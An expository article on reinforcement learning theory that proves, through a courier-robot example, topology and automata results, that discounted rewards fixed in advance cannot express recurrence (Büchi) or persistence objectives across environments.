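# Why discounted reward cannot express Büchi, recurrence and persistence objectives

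## What is asked of a reward and a discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions to take. The designer of the task sets a reward, a number that the agent receives after every step, and the agent looks for a way of acting that yields as much reward as possible. Many tasks have no natural end, and an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

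Some tasks concern only the long run. A recurrence objective (or Büchi objective, after the logician Richard Büchi) requires some event to happen infinitely often, such as a robot making a delivery. A persistence objective (or co-Büchi objective) requires some condition to hold permanently from some point on. Discounting puts nearly all the weight on the near future, which has no bearing on whether these objectives are met. Several proofs use this mismatch to show that no reward and discount factor that the designer fixes in advance will make such an objective optimal in every environment. The scope of these proofs depends on a few definitions, and most of all on what the designer knows when choosing the reward.

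### A courier with two routes

For example, a courier robot might travel between a yard and a dock. From the yard, it can take the ramp or the road. On the ramp, it reaches the dock in one step with probability p, and with probability 1−p it falls into a ditch and stays there forever. The road has no ditch, but traffic often blocks it, so in one step the robot reaches the dock with probability q and otherwise stays in the yard. From the dock, it can only drive back to the yard, and it always succeeds.

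This is a small finite Markov decision process, or environment for short. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines one by a finite set of states (here yard, dock and ditch), a starting state (the yard), a finite set of actions, and a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the courier, the two numbers p and q determine P. The standard assumption in reinforcement learning is that the designer knows the states and actions but not P, and that the agent learns about P only by acting and observing the results.

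A state's labels are the facts that hold in it. The dock is labelled "goal" and "safe", the yard is labelled "safe", and the ditch has neither label. A history is one infinite run of the environment (yard, dock, yard, yard, dock and so on). Where only the labels matter, a history is the infinite sequence of labels that the run produces.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The choice may depend on the whole past and may be random. A positional policy picks one fixed action in each state. The courier has two positional policies, "always ramp" and "always road", and infinitely many other policies, such as "ramp three times, then road forever".

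A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For the courier, an obvious choice is 1 for each arrival at the dock and 0 for everything else. A reward machine is more flexible. It has finitely many internal states, each with its own Markov reward, and moves between them as the run goes on. With two internal states, it could reward the first arrival at the dock and none of the later ones. The extra flexibility amounts to a finite memory. Alur and colleagues note that pairing each state of the environment with each state of the machine gives a larger environment in which the reward is an ordinary Markov reward.

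### Where the weight of a discounted return lies

The discounted return of a history with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a policy is the average of this sum over the histories the policy produces. A courier that always takes a perfectly safe ramp (p = 1) arrives at the dock every other step, so under the reward above its discounted return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²), or about 5.3 when γ = 0.9.

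There are good mathematical reasons for discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, points out that the return is always finite when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The central update in the standard algorithms is then also a contraction, which means it brings any two value estimates closer together, and this guarantees convergence.

We can assume without loss of generality that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c and adding a constant d multiplies every return by c and adds d/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies does not change. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same assumption for the same reason.

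Now consider everything that happens from step T onward. At best the agent earns 1 on each of those steps, so this part of the return is at most

S = γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + …

Multiplying by γ removes the leading term, so γS = S − γ^T, and therefore

S = γ^T/(1−γ).

If two histories share their first T transitions, their returns differ by at most γ^T/(1−γ), whatever happens afterwards. Most of what follows depends on this tail bound. It holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, including those from reward machines, because the argument uses only the size of the rewards.

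The weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1−γ), and the fraction from step T onward is γ^T. The effective horizon for a tolerance ε is the smallest T at which this fraction is no more than ε. Leike's formula for it is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. For a tolerance of 1%, the horizon is 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 steps at γ = 0.999. When γ is close to 1, the horizon for this tolerance is roughly 4.6/(1−γ), so each extra 9 in γ makes it about ten times longer. At γ = 0.9, the courier can make at most 22 deliveries within its horizon. All later deliveries together are worth less than 0.1, on a scale where the highest possible return is 10.

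A designer can make the effective horizon as long as desired, but it remains finite for any γ below 1. Hutter observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one. A longer horizon would solve any one of those tasks. Recurrence and persistence are harder to accommodate because no finite number of steps settles whether they hold.

### Objectives that no finite beginning can settle

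Temporal logic, the usual notation for such objectives, has an operator F ("finally", at some step from now on) and an operator G ("globally", at every step from now on). Recurrence is written GF goal, which means that at every step the goal label holds then or later, and so it holds infinitely often. Persistence is written FG safe, which means that the safe label holds at every step from some point on. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that it produces a history that meets the objective.

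The courier example shows how little the satisfaction probability depends on the first few hundred steps. Suppose p = 0.99. A robot that always takes the ramp is still running after 100 crossings with probability 0.37, and after 1,000 crossings with probability 0.00004. It survives infinitely many crossings with probability 0, so its satisfaction probability for GF goal is 0. "Always road" has satisfaction probability 1 for any q above 0, even if the road is open only one day in a million. "Ramp three times, then road for ever" has satisfaction probability 0.97. How often the robot reaches the goal makes no difference, as long as it keeps reaching it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) make a similar comparison in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*: a policy that is certain to succeed once every ten steps is better than one that, with probability one half, succeeds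 at every step and otherwise never succeeds.

Changing a finite beginning of a history never changes whether the history meets either objective. For recurrence, replacing the first n steps adds or removes at most finitely many occurrences of the goal, so it does not change whether the goal occurs infinitely often. For persistence, if the safe label holds at every step from m onward, then after the first n steps are changed it still holds from the later of m and n onward. Undoing the change gives the converse. *Half-Positional Objectives Recognized by Deterministic Büchi Automata* (2022) calls such objectives prefix-independent, and its definition also allows the new beginning to differ in length from the old one.

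Many familiar objectives lack this property. "Reach the dock at least once" can turn on a single step, and so can "never enter the ditch". Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, arranged objectives by how often a good thing has to occur. Their four basic classes are these, with "guarantee" as their name for what the reinforcement learning literature mostly calls reachability:

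| Class | Typical formula | What it requires | What a finite beginning can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G safe | safe at every step | failure only |
| Guarantee (reachability) | F goal | goal at least once | success only |
| Recurrence | GF goal | goal infinitely many times | nothing |
| Persistence | FG safe | safe at every step from some point on | nothing |

In the courier's world, the safety objective G safe and the persistence objective FG safe are equivalent because a robot that falls into the ditch never gets out. If a tow truck could pull it out, the objectives would differ, since a robot that falls in three times and then never again would fail G safe but satisfy FG safe.

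The negation of a safety objective is a guarantee objective (at some step, something unsafe happens), and the negation of a recurrence objective is a persistence objective (from some point on, the goal never occurs). Manna and Pnueli show that every safety or guarantee objective can be rewritten as a recurrence objective, and also as a persistence objective, but not the other way round. For example, they show that GF goal is not a safety objective. A safety objective accepts a history whenever each of its finite beginnings also begins some accepted history. Any finite beginning can be continued with infinitely many goals, so if GF goal were a safety objective, it would have to accept every history, which it does not.

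The classes also have a geometric description. Let the distance between two histories be 2^(−j), where j is the first position at which they differ, so that histories with a long common beginning are close together. Guarantee objectives are then the open sets, and safety objectives are the closed sets. "At least k visits to the goal" is an open set for each k, and GF goal is the intersection of these sets over all k. In general, recurrence objectives are countable intersections of open sets, and persistence objectives are countable unions of closed sets.

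Recurrence matters in practice because safety alone is too easy to satisfy. Manna and Pnueli give the example of several processes sharing a resource that only one may use at a time. A system that never lets any process use the resource meets this requirement but is useless. Similarly, a courier that stays in the yard forever meets the requirement to avoid the ditch.

At γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight of the return, but they do not determine whether the objective is met. In a finite environment, however, a policy's early behavior is good evidence of its later behavior. For example, if a robot following a positional policy on a safe ramp drives to the dock and back on the first day, it will do so every day. A reward could conceivably exploit this. To find out whether one can do so reliably, we have to consider policies in environments and define success.

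### What it means to express an objective

A reward and a discount factor express an objective in an environment if every policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective. Such a pair is called optimality-preserving. Alur and colleagues use this condition in their definition of a specification translation.

Every return-maximising policy must be good for the objective. If one good policy among them were enough, a reward of 0 everywhere would express any objective, because every policy would maximise return.

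The condition requires every policy that is optimal for the reward to be optimal for the objective, but it does not require the converse, which a Markov reward cannot always satisfy. Suppose that p = 1 and q = 0, so the ramp always works and the road is always shut. A robot that tries the road a thousand times and then takes the ramp forever meets GF goal with certainty. To make this policy optimal along with "always ramp", a Markov reward would have to make both actions optimal in the yard. But then trying the road forever would also be optimal, even though its satisfaction probability is 0. A suitable reward must therefore make some of the policies that meet the objective suboptimal.

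Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stronger condition. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies and require the return to reproduce the whole ranking. They argue that no algorithm finds the best policy in a complex environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the suboptimal ones. This makes sense for someone who wants to use a reward, but the weaker condition, which covers only the best policies, is better for an impossibility proof, because a reward that gets the best policies wrong also gets the ranking wrong.

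With the obvious reward for the courier, 1 per arrival at the dock, the condition can fail. When p = 0.99, q = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, "always ramp" earns a return of about 5.0 and "always road" about 0.92, although their satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 1. At γ = 0.999, the ramp earns 82.6 and the road 90.9, so the same reward expresses the objective in this environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) likewise notes that published schemes for turning long-run objectives into discounted rewards in general preserve optimality only with a suitable discount factor. But a suitable discount factor depends on p and q, which the designer may not know.

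It is therefore necessary to say what the reward and the discount factor may depend on. There are three versions of the question.

In the strictest version, the reward and discount factor may depend only on labels. The designer writes one reward machine that reads only the labels "goal" and "safe", which Alur and colleagues call an abstract reward machine, and chooses one discount factor. The pair has to work in every environment that uses those labels. This would let the designer specify a task once and reuse it.

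A more generous version lets the reward and discount factor depend on the states, the actions, the starting state and the labels, but not on the probabilities. The designer has the map of the yard, the dock and the ditch, and can set a separate reward for each transition on it. The pair must work for every P, which for the courier means every p and q. This matches what a designer usually knows in reinforcement learning, and it is the setting in which Alur and colleagues proved that such a pair does not always exist, even for reachability. A negative answer here also applies to the labels-only version, because a designer with the map could choose any reward that depends only on labels.

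In the least restrictive version of the question, the reward and discount factor may depend on everything, including the environment's transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues studied expressiveness within one given environment in 2021, for Markov rewards and several kinds of task. For recurrence and persistence, some reward and discount factor can express the objective in this sense, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

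### When the designer knows the probabilities

The proof starts from the fact that in every finite environment some positional policy maximises the satisfaction probability. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020) states this as a known result for parity objectives, which include recurrence and persistence. It holds because of what Hahn and colleagues and others call end components. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that an agent using only those actions can stay in the set for ever and get from any state in it to any other. The yard and the dock form one if the robot uses the road and q is above 0. The ditch forms another by itself.

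Under any policy, the states that a history visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. A history therefore meets GF goal when it settles in an end component and visits a goal state there infinitely often, and it meets FG safe when it settles in one that contains only safe states. The best an agent can do is maximise its chance of reaching a suitable end component and then satisfy the objective inside it. A positional policy is enough to maximise the chance of reaching a set of states. Once inside, the agent can meet GF goal by taking a fixed action in each state that follows a shortest path to a goal state. Since there are finitely many states, each attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of success, so the agent succeeds infinitely often with probability 1. To meet FG safe, it only needs to stay inside.

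The environment must have finitely many states. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) describes an environment with infinitely many states in which every finite-memory policy meets a certain persistence objective with probability 0, while an infinite-memory policy meets it with probability 1. A designer would therefore have no positional policy from which to construct a Markov reward there.

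In a finite environment, let π be a positional policy that maximises the satisfaction probability. The reward is 1 when the agent takes the action that π prescribes and 0 otherwise. Apart from a shift by 1, Skalse and Abate use this reward in their appendix to show that a Markov reward can single out any chosen positional policy. An agent that follows π earns 1 on every step, for the maximum return of 1/(1−γ). A policy that departs from π at step t with probability δ > 0 loses δγ^t, which is positive for any γ above 0. So every return-maximising policy takes the same actions as π with probability 1, and therefore has the same distribution over histories and the same satisfaction probability.

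The construction works for every discount factor between 0 and 1, even for γ = 0.1, where the effective horizon is two steps. A short horizon is enough because the designer already did all the long-run reasoning when finding π, so maximizing the reward no longer requires foresight.

That is also why the construction is of little use for learning. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.1, the designer would reward the courier for taking the road. If the states, actions, labels and reward stay the same but the probabilities change to p = 1 and q = 0, the courier will sit in the yard forever, collecting the full reward, next to a perfect ramp. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction for tasks that refer to what an agent could have done. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly for such a task, but except in trivial cases no single reward does so in every environment. They consider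 a reward that works in only one environment inadequate, because choosing it requires detailed knowledge of that environment, which reinforcement learning is largely meant to do without. Whether or not one shares this view, an impossibility proof for recurrence or persistence in finite environments can succeed only if the designer has to fix the reward before knowing the probabilities.

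## Proofs about single histories

If the reward may depend only on labels, no combination of reward and discount factor expresses recurrence or persistence in every environment. The proof does not require probabilities. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single history, so maximising the return selects the right policies only if histories that meet the objective have higher returns than histories that fail it.

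### Late success against early success

Let A be the history in which the goal label is absent for n steps and then holds forever. Let B be the history in which it holds for n steps and then never again. A meets GF goal and B does not. The same pair works for persistence if the label is "safe" instead of "goal", because from step n onward A is always safe and B is always unsafe.

Suppose the reward is 1 at each step where the label holds and 0 elsewhere. A's return is then a fraction γ^n of the maximum, and B's is 1−γ^n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, these fractions are 0.366 and 0.634, so the history that fails the objective has the higher return. A has the higher return only if γ^n is more than one half, or equivalently if γ exceeds 2^(−1/n). This bound is 0.933 for n = 10, 0.9931 for n = 100 and 0.99931 for n = 1,000, and it tends to 1 as n grows. For any γ below 1, B therefore has the higher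 return once n is large enough. At γ = 0.99, this happens from n = 69 onward.

A reward machine can postpone the problem. For example, a machine that counts the first 1,000 steps, gives no reward during them, and then gives a reward of 1 for each goal step postpones it by 1,000 steps. At n = 100 it ranks A and B correctly, because all of B's goal steps fall within the first 1,000. At n = 1,069, however, B receives rewards on steps 1,000 to 1,068 and A receives them from step 1,069 onward, and 69 steps are again enough to give B the higher return.

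### Why no threshold on the return works

To cover all rewards at once, write R(w) for the return of a label sequence w. The only assumptions are that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the reward at each step depends only on the labels so far. This includes all reward machines that read labels, and even rewards that would need infinite memory. (In the abstract reward machines of Alur and colleagues, the reward depends on the label of the next state, which shifts the count by one step and makes no difference to the argument.)

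If two sequences agree on their first T labels, their returns differ by at most γ^T/(1−γ), by the tail bound. This bound tends to 0 as T grows, so R is continuous, which means that histories with a long common beginning have nearly equal returns.

Let Aₙ and Bₙ be the two histories in the example. Aₙ agrees for the first n steps with the history "never", in which the goal never occurs, so R(Aₙ) tends to R(never) as n grows. Bₙ agrees for the first n steps with "always", in which the goal holds at every step, so R(Bₙ) tends to R(always).

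Suppose a history meets the objective exactly when its return is at least c. Every Aₙ meets the objective, so every R(Aₙ) is at least c, and so is their limit, R(never). This is a contradiction, because "never" fails the objective. Now suppose a history meets the objective exactly when its return is greater than c. Every Bₙ fails the objective, so every R(Bₙ) is at most c, and so is their limit, R(always). This is also a contradiction, because "always" meets the objective. The argument holds for every bounded reward, every threshold c and every γ below 1.

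The histories with return at least c form a closed set, because if a history w has return below c, so does every history that agrees with w for long enough. By the same reasoning, the histories with return greater than c form an open set. Recurrence and persistence are not closed, because the histories Aₙ meet both objectives but converge to one that fails both. They are not open either, because the histories Bₙ fail both but converge to one that meets both.

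The core of this argument is a published theorem about weighted automata, which are finite-state devices that read an infinite sequence and assign a number to each transition they take. A discounted-sum automaton adds up these numbers with weights γ^t, so a reward machine that reads only labels is a deterministic discounted-sum automaton. Chatterjee et al. prove in *Quantitative Languages* that no discounted-sum automaton separates the histories that meet a recurrence objective from the others by a gap, meaning that the infimum of the values on one side lies above the supremum on the other. They prove the same for persistence. Their proof uses sequences like Aₙ and Bₙ. It also covers nondeterministic automata, which may have several runs on the same history and take the value of the best one, so even a machine that guessed the future correctly could not produce such a gap.

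### A return that never misranks is constant

A designer could do without a gap if every history that meets the objective earned more than every history that fails, even by a tiny amount. The four histories rule out this weaker condition too. If R(Aₙ) is greater than R(Bₙ) for every n, then in the limit R(never) is at least R(always), so a history that fails earns at least as much as one that meets the objective.

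One can also allow ties and ask only that no failing history ever earn more than a satisfying one. The only returns that pass this test are constant. The proof is a short deduction from continuity, not a theorem quoted from the automata literature:

1. Take any two histories x and y, whether or not they meet the objective.
2. For each T, let x′ consist of the first T labels of x followed by the goal label forever. Let y′ consist of the first T labels of y followed by no goal ever again. Then x′ meets the objective and y′ fails it, whatever the first T labels were.
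3. By assumption, R(x′) is at least R(y′).
4. As T grows, R(x′) tends to R(x) and R(y′) tends to R(y). So R(x) is at least R(y).
5. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that R(y) is at least R(x). The two returns are therefore equal.

Only step 2 depends on the objective. It uses the fact that histories that meet the objective lie arbitrarily close to every history, and so do histories that fail it. In topological terms, both sets are dense. The proof works for any objective with this property, including every prefix-independent objective that some histories meet and others fail.

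*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) proves a related theorem about functions that assign values to histories. It extends safety and liveness from yes-or-no objectives to such functions. No finite beginning can rule out an ordinary liveness objective, so the objective is a dense set. For functions with real values, safety means that the histories with value at least v form a closed set for every v. If the function attains its upper bounds, as a return does, liveness means that all these sets, up to the highest value, are dense. A set that is both closed and dense contains every history, so a function that is both safe and live gives every history the highest value. The paper proves that exactly one function is both for any given range of values. The argument about rankings instead assumes nothing about the return except that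 it never misranks, but both proofs combine closed sets with dense ones.

Boker and colleagues also describe an imaginary monitor that reads a history step by step and tracks which values are still possible. For a discounted return, these values lie in an interval that shrinks to a point, whereas for the objective GF goal, both "true" and "false" remain possible at every step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) also rank histories in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where a partial ordering of trajectories is one of three kinds of task. They prove that some of these orderings have no adequate Markov reward. Adding memory to the reward does not make recurrence or persistence expressible when the reward depends only on labels, because the constant-return proof already allows unlimited memory.

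### An environment with two choices

The argument so far compares histories, but an optimality-preserving reward is defined in terms of policies in an environment. We can connect the two with an environment in which the agent makes only one choice, in the starting state. Each action leads into a fixed chain of states that ends in a loop, so that choice determines the whole history. Alur and colleagues use this construction in a proof about rewards averaged over the long run.

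The environment must be finite, so both histories must eventually repeat. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, call a history with a finite beginning followed by a loop a lasso. The histories in step 2 have this form, since they repeat one label forever after their first T labels.

The proof must also fix a label for the starting state and consider only histories that begin with it. Histories that share a starting state must begin with the same label, but A begins without the goal and B begins with it. A reward machine could in principle treat these two beginnings differently, so comparing A and B does not by itself give a counterexample.

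Suppose first that two such histories x and y have different returns, with R(x) greater than R(y) by ε. Choose T of at least 1 and large enough for γ^T/(1−γ) to be less than ε/2. Let v be the first T labels of x followed by no goal ever again, and let w be the first T labels of y followed by the goal forever. Then

R(v) > R(x) − ε/2 = R(y) + ε/2 > R(w).

The history v fails the objective and w meets it, but v has the higher return. In the environment that offers a choice between them, the policy that maximises return chooses v and has satisfaction probability 0, while choosing w has satisfaction probability 1. If instead all histories with this first label have the same return, every policy maximises return, including the one that chooses a failing history. In both cases the reward and discount factor are not optimality-preserving.

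For the reward of 1 per goal step, this recipe reproduces the original example with one step added at the front. Suppose a courier firm must sign one of two contracts. The first brings no deliveries for 100 days and then one every day forever. The second brings a delivery every day for 100 days and then none. Both contracts start the day after signing, and there is no delivery on the day of signing. The environment has 203 states. At γ = 0.99, the first contract earns 0.362 of the highest possible return and the second earns 0.628, so a firm that maximises return signs the second.

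Making the differences between returns smaller only delays the failure. If γ = 0.99 and R(x) exceeds R(y) by 1% of the highest possible return, T = 528 is enough. The construction works with any difference, however small, but without one the reward provides no guidance.

### Reachability and safety compared

For single histories, discounted reward can still express reachability and safety. With a reward of 1 per goal step, the return is greater than 0 exactly when the goal occurs at least once. With a reward of 1 per safe step, the return equals its maximum of 1/(1−γ) exactly when every step is safe, because an unsafe step at time t reduces the return by γ^t. Both statements hold for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

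These two rewards also express the objectives in every environment without chance. If the goal is reachable, the best return is positive, and a policy that might miss the goal could earn more by always following the best history. If permanent safety is possible, only policies that are certain to stay safe earn the maximum. If the objective is impossible, every policy is equally good for it. Recurrence and persistence therefore fail even without uncertain transitions, which the proof of Alur and colleagues needs for reachability.

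The return can rank histories correctly for reachability, but it cannot equal 1 on every history that reaches the goal and 0 on every other. If it did, every history Aₙ would have value 1, and by continuity so would "never", which should have value 0. *Quantitative Languages* also contains this argument. This limitation hints at the later failure, because once a policy's value is an average over histories, the size of the return matters as well as its rank.

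Unlike discounted reward, the long-run average of the rewards ignores any finite beginning, so it ranks every Aₙ above every Bₙ. But with a reward of 1 per goal step, a history that visits the goal once every j steps has an average of 1/j, which can be arbitrarily close to 0, the average of a history that never visits it. If the visits become rarer and rarer, the average is exactly 0 even though there are infinitely many of them. *Quantitative Languages* shows that no automaton that averages its weights separates recurrence from its negation by a gap. For persistence, deterministic automata of this kind cannot achieve such a gap either, but a nondeterministic one can, by guessing when the last unsafe step has passed. An ordinary reward machine is deterministic and cannot make that guess.

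### What thresholds on a discounted sum can define

In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021), Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi compare the discounted sums of sequences of integers between −μ and μ with a threshold. For any discount factor and any rational threshold, the tests "at most", "at least" and "equal to" define safety objectives, and "less than", "greater than" and "not equal to" define guarantee objectives. They reuse a proof that Bansal and Vardi had given for the threshold 0, which *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) presents as a proof by contradiction. If the test "at most 0" were not a safety objective, some sequence with a positive sum would have arbitrarily long beginnings that could still lead to a sum of at most 0. Sequences with long common beginnings have nearly equal sums, which rules this out.

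For example, suppose γ = 1/2, the rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the test is whether the discounted sum is at most 0. A running balance starts at 0, and each step doubles it and adds the new reward. On this scale, all future rewards together contribute between −1 and 1. Once the balance is 2 or more, the discounted sum must be positive and the test has failed. Once it is −1 or less, the sum cannot be positive and the test has succeeded. The only other balances are 0 and 1, so an automaton with four states is enough, and it rejects a sequence only by entering a state it can never leave. No such automaton can recognise recurrence, because a history can fail recurrence even if success remains possible after every step.

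The balance takes only finitely many relevant values here because 1/γ is an integer. *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018) uses integer values of 1/γ to build finite automata that compare the discounted sums of two sequences. Bansal and colleagues prove that the tests for a fixed threshold also have finite automata when 1/γ is an integer, but not otherwise. The usual choices of γ in reinforcement learning, such as 0.9 and 0.99, do not make 1/γ an integer.

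For every rational γ between 1/2 and 1, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010), in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, consider the set of histories in which the discounted number of occurrences of a given label is at least 1. One history in this set lies exactly on the threshold, and no finite prefix of it determines whether the full history is in the set. An automaton would have to be in a different state after every step of this history, so no finite automaton can recognise the set. Thresholds on discounted sums can therefore define some sets that finite automata cannot, but they cannot define GF goal, for which a two-state automaton suffices.

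The complications disappear when no history has a return close to the threshold c. Suppose that every return differs from c by more than 1% of the maximum, and that γ = 0.99. Histories that agree for 459 steps have returns within 1% of the maximum of each other, so the first 459 steps determine which side of c the return is on. Chatterjee and colleagues use this argument to show that a threshold with such a margin always has a finite automaton. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, call the time after which nothing can change the answer to a threshold question the "event horizon". Recurrence and persistence have no such time, so the argument gives another proof that discounted reward cannot express them with a gap between the returns and the threshold.

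### Which assumptions the proofs need

The rewards must be bounded. If the reward for a goal at step t were γ^(−t), it would cancel the discount, so the return would count the visits to the goal and be infinite exactly when GF goal holds. But a reward machine that reads finitely many labels has only finitely many rewards, so they are bounded.

The discount must also take effect at every step, but it need not have the form γ^t. Boker and colleagues call a function on histories discounting if, for every tolerance, some number of initial steps determines its value to within that tolerance. The constant-return proof uses only this property, so it also applies to any other fixed, decreasing weights with a finite sum, and to discount factors that vary with the label, provided each factor is below 1.

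The proof fails if the discount factor can equal 1. For example, suppose each visit to the goal gives a reward of 1−γ and the discount γ applies only at these visits. A history with k visits then has a return of 1−γ^k, and a history with infinitely many visits has a return of 1, so the threshold "at least 1" defines GF goal exactly. The return is no longer continuous, since every Aₙ has a return of 1 and "never" has a return of 0.

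Temporal logics with discounting avoid the result in a similar way if they keep some undiscounted operators. Almagor and colleagues observe that a logic in which every "eventually" is discounted cannot express the undiscounted "eventually", and their own logic includes both. In that logic, one can combine an ordinary "at every step" with an "eventually" whose value halves with each step of waiting. The value of a history is (1/2)^k, where k is the longest wait for the next goal, or 0 if the waits have no upper limit. Every Aₙ has a positive value and every Bₙ has the value 0. A history that eventually repeats has a positive value exactly when it satisfies GF goal. But this value depends on the longest wait in the whole history, which no discounted sum of bounded rewards can represent.

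Two further assumptions concern what the designer knows. One is that γ does not depend on the environment. If the designer knew n in the contract example, any γ between 2^(−1/n) and 1 would make the firm sign the right contract. The other is that the reward depends only on labels. A designer with a map of the 203 states could reward signing the first contract, because nothing in that environment is uncertain.

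## Proofs about policies when the transition probabilities are unknown

A designer with a map can reward the right contract because each choice in that environment has one certain outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice may depend on probabilities that are not on the map. In that case, no reward and discount factor chosen in advance can express recurrence or persistence for all possible probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the states, the actions and the whole past.

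### A risky route and a slow one

Suppose the courier in the two-route example now stays at the dock forever once it arrives. As before, the ramp succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in the ditch, and each attempt on the road succeeds with probability q. "Always ramp" reaches the dock with probability p, while "always road" reaches it with probability 1 for any q above 0, because the chance of n failures in a row is (1−q)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

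Let the reward be 1 for each step that begins at the dock and 0 for every other step, and express each return as a fraction of the maximum, 1/(1−γ). The ramp earns γp. The road first succeeds on the k-th attempt with probability q(1−q)^(k−1), and the rewards from then on are worth γ^k, so the road earns

γq + γ²q(1−q) + γ³q(1−q)² + … = γq/(1 − γ(1−q)).

This is more than γp exactly when

γ > (1 − q/p)/(1 − q).

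For any Markov reward, some positional policy maximises the discounted return, so a mixed policy, such as trying the road for a while and then the ramp, cannot do better than both the road policy and the ramp policy.

For p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the threshold is 0.991. At γ = 0.99 the ramp's expected return is 0.099 and the road's is 0.090, so a robot that maximises expected return chooses the ramp, which has a 10% chance of reaching the dock, over the road, which is certain to reach it. The road takes 1,000 steps on average, but 99% of the weight of the return lies in the first 459. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect on average returns as a 1% chance of the run ending after every step. With that risk, a robot on the road would reach the dock before the run ends only about 9% of the time.

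Raising γ to 0.999 makes the road better, with 0.50 against 0.10 for the ramp. But if q is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the ramp is better again, with 0.100 against 0.091 for the road. For a fixed p, each tenfold drop in q requires roughly one more 9 in γ to keep the road better. The road is better at every discount factor only when p is no larger than q.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example. The risky action succeeds with probability 0.5, and the other action leads to a waiting state from which the agent moves to the goal with probability ε per step. Their formulas for the two returns imply that waiting has the higher return only if ε exceeds (1−γ)/γ, which is about 1% at γ = 0.99.

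These calculations cover only one reward. A designer with a map could choose a different one, for example by rewarding the robot for taking the road. The general result has to rule out all such rewards.

### The reward comes first, then the probabilities

Alur and colleagues proved this general result for reachability. They describe a set of states, actions and labels for which every combination of reward machine and discount factor fails for some choice of the transition probabilities. The result depends on the designer fixing the reward and γ before the probabilities are chosen, because a designer who knew the probabilities could work out an optimal policy and reward the robot for following it.

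Their environment has four states, which we can call the yard, the dock, the queue and the ditch. In the yard, the robot has two actions. The first, the ramp, leads to the dock with probability p₁ and otherwise to the ditch. The second leads to the queue with probability p₂ and otherwise to the ditch. At each step in the queue, the robot stays there with probability p₃ and moves to the dock with probability 1−p₃. It never leaves the dock or the ditch. The robot only has a choice in the yard, so there are two deterministic policies, "ramp" and "queue", and every other policy picks between them at random.

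The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some reward with values between 0 and 1, together with some γ, is optimality-preserving for all values of p₁, p₂ and p₃.

1. Set all three probabilities to 1. The ramp now always works and the queue never moves, so the satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0. Let G be the return from taking the ramp and staying at the dock, and W the return from queueing forever. G must be greater than W, because otherwise "queue" would maximise return. Let ε be the difference G − W.
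2. Choose t large enough for γ^t/(1−γ) to be at most ε/2. Let Wₜ be the part of W that the robot earns by joining the queue and spending t further steps in it. Rewards are never negative, so Wₜ is at most W, and therefore G ≥ Wₜ + ε ≥ Wₜ + γ^t/(1−γ) + ε/2.
3. Keep p₂ = 1 and choose p₃ below 1 but close enough to it that 1 − p₃^t ≤ (ε/8)(1−γ). With probability p₃^t the robot is still in the queue after those t steps, and then its return is at most Wₜ + γ^t/(1−γ). Otherwise its return is at most 1/(1−γ), but this case is so unlikely that it adds at most ε/8 to the average. "Queue" therefore earns at most Wₜ + γ^t/(1−γ) + ε/8.
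4. Choose p₁ below 1 but large enough that p₁G ≥ Wₜ + γ^t/(1−γ) + ε/4. This is possible because, by step 2, G itself exceeds the right-hand side by at least ε/4. "Ramp" earns at least p₁G, since the return in the ditch cannot be negative.
5. "Ramp" therefore earns at least ε/8 more than "queue". But "queue" now reaches the dock with probability 1, and "ramp" only with probability p₁. The reward and discount factor are not optimality-preserving after all.

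Alur and colleagues' constants are consistent, and more generous than necessary. For example, with a reward of 1 for each step that begins at the dock and γ = 0.99, we get G = 99, W = 0 and ε = 99. The smallest suitable t is 70, and p₃ = 0.9982 and p₁ = 0.75 meet the conditions in steps 3 and 4. The proof guarantees that the ramp's return exceeds the queue's by at least 12.4. The actual returns are 74.25 for the ramp and 14.97 for the queue.

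A discount factor of 0.9995 would correct this mistake, because the queue would then have the higher return. But with the discount factor fixed at 0.9995, a slower queue causes the same mistake. Choosing the discount factor after the probabilities are given is a different problem, and it has positive results.

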